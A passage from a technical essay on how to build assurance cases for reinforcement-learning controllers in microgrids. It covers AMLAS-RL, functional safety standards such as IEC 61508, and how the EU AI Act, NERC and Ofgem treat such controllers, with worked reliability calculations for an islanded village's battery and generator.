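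Larger projects are putting new control systems into service, but their descriptions don't mention reinforcement learning. Oak Ridge National Laboratory is testing a microgrid control platform in its laboratory before a demonstration with EPB, the utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee. T&D World's *ORNL and EPB Collaborate on Advanced Microgrid Technology to Enhance Power Reliability* reports that the project adds nearly 58 MWh of storage across five microgrids, which can supply more than 1,000 homes as well as fire stations and grocery stores. Testing in the laboratory first makes sense because a mistake in the field would affect many people.

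Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has assessed energy storage at more than 60 sites, according to *From Analytics to Field Validation* (Wu, 2026). Wu names inadequate tools for modelling and valuing storage as a significant barrier to its wider use. This suggests that the weakness in the Brussels battery models extends beyond small research projects.

These announcements do not rule out a learned dispatcher already at work in some microgrid, since companies need not publish their trials.

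Southwest Research Institute and Southern Methodist University in Texas have the plan closest to the tests described here. Power Progress' *SwRI, SMU to develop AI controller for microgrids* (2026) describes a controller that will coordinate a battery with hydrogen storage, using a dispatch strategy learned on a digital twin. The researchers will then test it on hardware that includes a real 250 kW, 500 kWh battery while emulating rapid load changes and grid disturbances. The project has a grant of about 130,000 dollars and had published no results when it was announced in July 2026. If the digital twin also supplies the controller's safety limits, the real battery will be the only independent check on the dispatch strategy and the limits. The test will be most useful if it runs the battery down until it disconnects.

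## Assurance cases, standards and law

An operator deciding whether to let a learned controller run a battery needs a written argument, called an assurance case, that connects evidence such as a discharge test, a thousand simulated years and a safety layer. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a common definition, under which the case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case made for a village's conditions in June therefore doesn't cover the same controller in January.

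An assurance case starts with a top-level claim specific enough to be proven false. An argument breaks that claim into smaller and smaller claims until each rests on evidence, such as a test record or a proof. The case also includes its context, meaning the equipment and conditions it covers, and any assumptions made without evidence.

### A case for one microgrid

The islanded community in the earlier examples has a battery sold as 500 kWh and a generator that needs 15 minutes to start and warm up. Suppose a learned policy decides when to run the generator, and the operator's top claim is that the policy's decisions will cause lost load less than once in ten years while charge, load and temperature stay within the simulator's validated range.

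A bad dispatch decision causes lost load only if the policy proposes a command that leaves too little reserve, the safety layer lets it through, and the fallback then doesn't restore enough power in time. The assurance case needs a claim about each of these failures, plus a claim about the simulator.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely proposes a command that leaves less than 15 minutes of reserve | Held-out weeks, random simulated years, a search for bad scenarios | The simulator |
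| The safety layer blocks such commands | Review and tests of its code, replays of its look-ahead check | The code, and the battery model inside the layer |
| The fallback restores supply in time | Record of generator starts, including cold ones; timed drills of the switch to the old rules | The real generator, and the battery model if a charge reading triggers the fallback |
| The simulator matches the equipment within the stated range | Full discharge tests, predictions for held-out weeks, checks of settings after firmware updates | The real battery and load |

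**The fourth claim carries the other three.** Suppose simulation shows that the policy proposes 20 unsafe commands a year, that the layer passes one in 100 of them, and that the fallback then fails one time in 50. Multiplying these gives 0.004 outages a year, or one in 250 years, which is 25 times better than the top claim requires. But if the real battery disconnects early, the policy, layer and fallback may all overestimate the reserve at once, as the planner and safety layer did in the Brussels houses. Let $q$ be the probability of such a fault, and suppose it would cause two outages a year. The top claim then needs

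$$(1-q)\times 0.004+q\times 2\le 0.1$$

which holds only if $q$ is below 4.8%. The operator must therefore be more than 95% sure that the battery has no such fault.

Changing the design can partly reduce reliance on the simulator. For example, a fallback rule that keeps a generator running on every cold night does not depend on knowing how much energy the battery holds in the cold. The operator then needs evidence about the generator and the thermometer, which is much easier to get.

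### AMLAS and its version for reinforcement learning

Developers who write their own assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. AMLAS, from the University of York, counters this with a fixed six-stage process that runs alongside development. Each stage adds a piece of the argument with its evidence, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The first two stages set safety requirements for the whole system and translate them for the learned component. The third stage changes most, because a reinforcement learning team usually has no fixed data set. The simulator produces the data as the policy acts, so the team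 has to apply AMLAS's four data tests to the simulator.

For a microgrid, accuracy would mean that the simulated battery cuts off at the same point as the real one. Completeness would mean that the simulated weather includes cold, windless weeks. Relevance would mean that the policy trains on gauge readings with realistic errors instead of the exact charge. Balance would mean that the policy trains for enough hours with a nearly empty battery to learn what to do then. Many of the simulators described earlier would not meet at least one of these requirements.

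The third stage also produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. The fourth stage is training and testing the policy, the fifth is verification, and the sixth is testing the policy inside the complete system. The team logs whole sequences of states at this last stage, since the decision that caused a failure may have come many steps earlier.

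Imrie and colleagues tried the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, while spending little time in unsafe zones and avoiding an obstacle. The verifiers ran 500 random trials, then 250 that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle.

| Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, random trials | Verifiers, starts near the obstacle |
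|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed every random test but failed two of the three requirements in the targeted test, so Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the third stage. The equivalent test for a microgrid would start every trial on a calm, cold evening with the battery at 15% and the generator just switched off.

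The passes are weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 63%. An average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed under 20, as required. The paper's formulas for a further check, on a simplified probability model, also swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As written, a vehicle that collides in at least 60% of its missions would satisfy them. The reported percentages suggest that the researchers checked the properties they meant to, but an outside reader of a safety case should look for such errors.

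AMLAS-RL requires a simulator that replicates the real dynamics, but Imrie and colleagues assume they have one in their vehicle example. They leave the evidence for moving from simulation to a physical robot to future work. For a power system, the validation methods that grid engineers developed after 1996 could supply part of that evidence.

AMLAS also covers only the learned component. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes companion guidance called SACE, which has eight stages and covers the whole system in its environment. In the community's case, that would include the generator, the charge gauge and whoever has to restart the network at night.

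### What functional safety standards ask for

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level allows at most $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, and each higher level is ten times stricter. By the $3/T$ rule, a team would need about 34 failure-free years of testing to show that a policy meets even the lowest level.

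Engineers seldom try to measure the failure rate of software this way. The standard instead calls for a development process in which engineers specify what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review that code and test it systematically. The methods are stricter at higher levels.

A trained network provides little that can be used at any of these steps. Its designers specified a reward, which ranks outcomes but doesn't state the correct command for each situation. No single weight implements the rule about keeping 15 minutes of reserve, so there is nothing to trace that requirement to. Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests have run. In a simple network one input runs all of it, so testing on data from a single mild afternoon would give full coverage. Imrie and colleagues write that conventional functional safety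 standards have traditionally failed to address the characteristics of software based on machine learning.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes how functional safety might apply to AI. It classifies AI technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, and uses of AI by how directly the AI is involved in the safety function. As a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could comply with. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to provide such requirements.

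The usual approach is to keep the learned policy out of the safety function. The policy handles ordinary dispatch, and a safety layer that engineers can specify and review handles protection. The policy still affects safety because it determines how often the layer has to act. If it proposes one unsafe command a week and the layer misses one in 1,000, an unsafe command gets through about once every 19 years. If a retrained policy proposes three a day, one gets through about every 11 months with the same layer.

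### Electricity in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply as high-risk.

The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Systems listed in Annex III, which include those in electricity supply, have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028. Controllers already in service on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining a policy every night would count as a significant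 change.

It is harder to determine whether a learned dispatcher is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation and similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A dispatcher sold to save fuel may appear to be excluded, but it could still qualify if its failure could turn off the heating in an islanded village in winter.

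The European Commission's draft guidelines define the category narrowly. The law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that a system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure and the government has designated its operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. A village cooperative may well lack that designation, which would put its controller outside the category even if residents have no other source of power.

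Among the draft's examples, a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but demand forecasting is not, as long as other systems handle the core safety functions. The European Commission also does not class a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes as high-risk. It accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability but sees no direct link to harm. None of the electricity examples is a controller that dispatches equipment by itself. The Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector* expects final guidelines by the end of 2026.

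A safety layer complicates this classification. A layer of hand-written rules performs a safety function but may not count as AI, because the Act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The policy is AI, but its failure endangers nobody if the layer catches its mistakes. A provider could then argue that neither part is a high-risk AI system. That argument holds only if the layer contains the policy's errors, so it depends on the same claim about the simulator as the safety case.

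For electricity systems that do qualify, the provider assesses its own compliance. The Omnibus has a new list of the systems that outside assessors may be approved to assess, and the only Annex III systems on it are biometric. The Act has no rules on compensation. The Florence School of Regulation points out that revised EU product liability law now covers software, but that national law, which differs between countries, governs damage to a network from a malfunctioning AI system.

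During the delay to the EU's AI rules, network operators must still follow its rules on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical infrastructure, as well as energy law and technical safety requirements, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*.

### North America and Britain

NERC's standards project on the computing loads described earlier, which Mali (2026) summarises in *Reliability Compliance Update*, treats AI as a consumer of electricity. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to a US Department of Energy request that followed a 2023 executive order, discussed AI as a tool for running the grid but concentrated on its potential benefits.

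No NERC standard appears to deal specifically with machine learning in real-time control. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wrote in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025) that the electric sector had no widespread regulation of AI and that standards would not keep pace with adoption. An operator using a learned controller would still have to meet existing NERC standards. Those standards cover the bulk power system, so they don't apply to most village microgrids.

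Stewart and colleagues also report that large utilities can test several tools in their own facilities, while small ones usually buy finished products and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed. Many small utilities have still adopted new digital technology quickly, because regulators watch them less closely. A village that buys a learned controller may therefore depend on a vendor for the training simulator, the test records and the safety layer's battery model. Without access to these, its operator could neither write nor support the fourth claim in the case above.

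Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher, offers the most detailed set of controls for the sector. His AAIGF-E framework, released in April 2026, contains 111 controls in 11 domains for AI in bulk electric systems. It covers uses such as load forecasting, coordinating distributed resources and supporting operators' decisions. Rana maps the controls to five documents: NERC's cybersecurity standards, the US government's AI risk framework, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and international standards for industrial cybersecurity and AI management. A second paper, from May 2026, uses the framework to look for gaps in NERC's cybersecurity rules.

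An auditor could work through such a list, which helps a utility that doesn't know where to begin. But none of the five documents is a functional safety standard. A controller can have excellent access control, logging and governance and still use the wrong cut-off for its battery.

Britain relies on guidance. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), published by the energy regulator Ofgem and now in its second edition, emphasises clear accountability, proportionate assurance and effective oversight as AI deployment grows. Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice and encourages companies to adopt it.

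### How much authority to give a learned controller

Operators and researchers could take three positions, and the law in most places leaves the choice to the operator.

The most cautious option is to keep learned controllers advisory. A bad recommendation does nothing until someone acts on it, the existing rules keep running, and the operator builds a record of what the policy would have done. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning in this role, giving control-room staff information and recommendations.

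The safety of an advisory system depends on how well people review its recommendations. A dispatch policy that decides every minute makes 1,440 recommendations a day, and a village has nobody to check them. A reviewer may also have no better information than the policy. In the example of five modest errors, a person who saw a gauge reading of 30% and a calculated reserve of 28.5 minutes would have approved the plan. Stewart and colleagues also worry that, in the longer term, reliance on AI could leave people without an understanding of the grid it helps them run. Advisory use suits next-day switching plans far better than minute-by-minute dispatch or emergency load shedding.

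Another approach is to put a verified safety layer between the policy and the grid. Engineers can check a few pages of rules much more thoroughly than a network with thousands of weights, and the operator can retrain the policy without redoing the whole safety case. This fits Stewart and colleagues' advice that high-consequence actions may need hybrid designs with a fallback and manual control, while low-consequence ones can tolerate more automation.

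The word "verified" is the weak point because it usually means only that the code follows its rules. The guarantee therefore holds only under the conditions described earlier. Wide safety margins use more fuel, so an owner will also be tempted to narrow them after a year without incidents.

The third position is to give the controller more authority in stages as operating evidence accumulates. Each stage limits the damage an unknown fault can do, and the evidence comes from the real equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) supports a similar approach in planning, in which utilities sort possible uses into ready now, emerging and future, and choose safeguards according to the consequences of failure.

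However, a safe record at one stage may be no evidence that the next is safe. Suppose the community lets its policy keep the generator off until the battery's gauge falls to 60%. After a year without an outage, the community lowers the limit to 45%, and a year later to 30%. The battery has the same five errors as before, and the generator still needs 15 minutes.

| Stage | Generator must start at a reading of | Battery life in the model | Real battery life |
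|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 71 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 2 | 45% | 50 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 3 | 30% | 28.5 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

The first two stages pass without an incident, but the third blacks out the community. Two years without an incident gave no evidence about the cut-off, because the battery never came near it. By the $3/T$ rule, they were weak evidence even about the conditions that did occur.

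Staging is still the best of the three positions if each move to the next stage is based on measurements of the equipment, not on the absence of blackouts. It also combines well with the others, since a controller can start by only giving advice and then act behind a safety layer whose limits widen over time. The community could run the full discharge test described earlier before the first stage, and repeat it on a cold night before letting the policy turn the generator off in winter.
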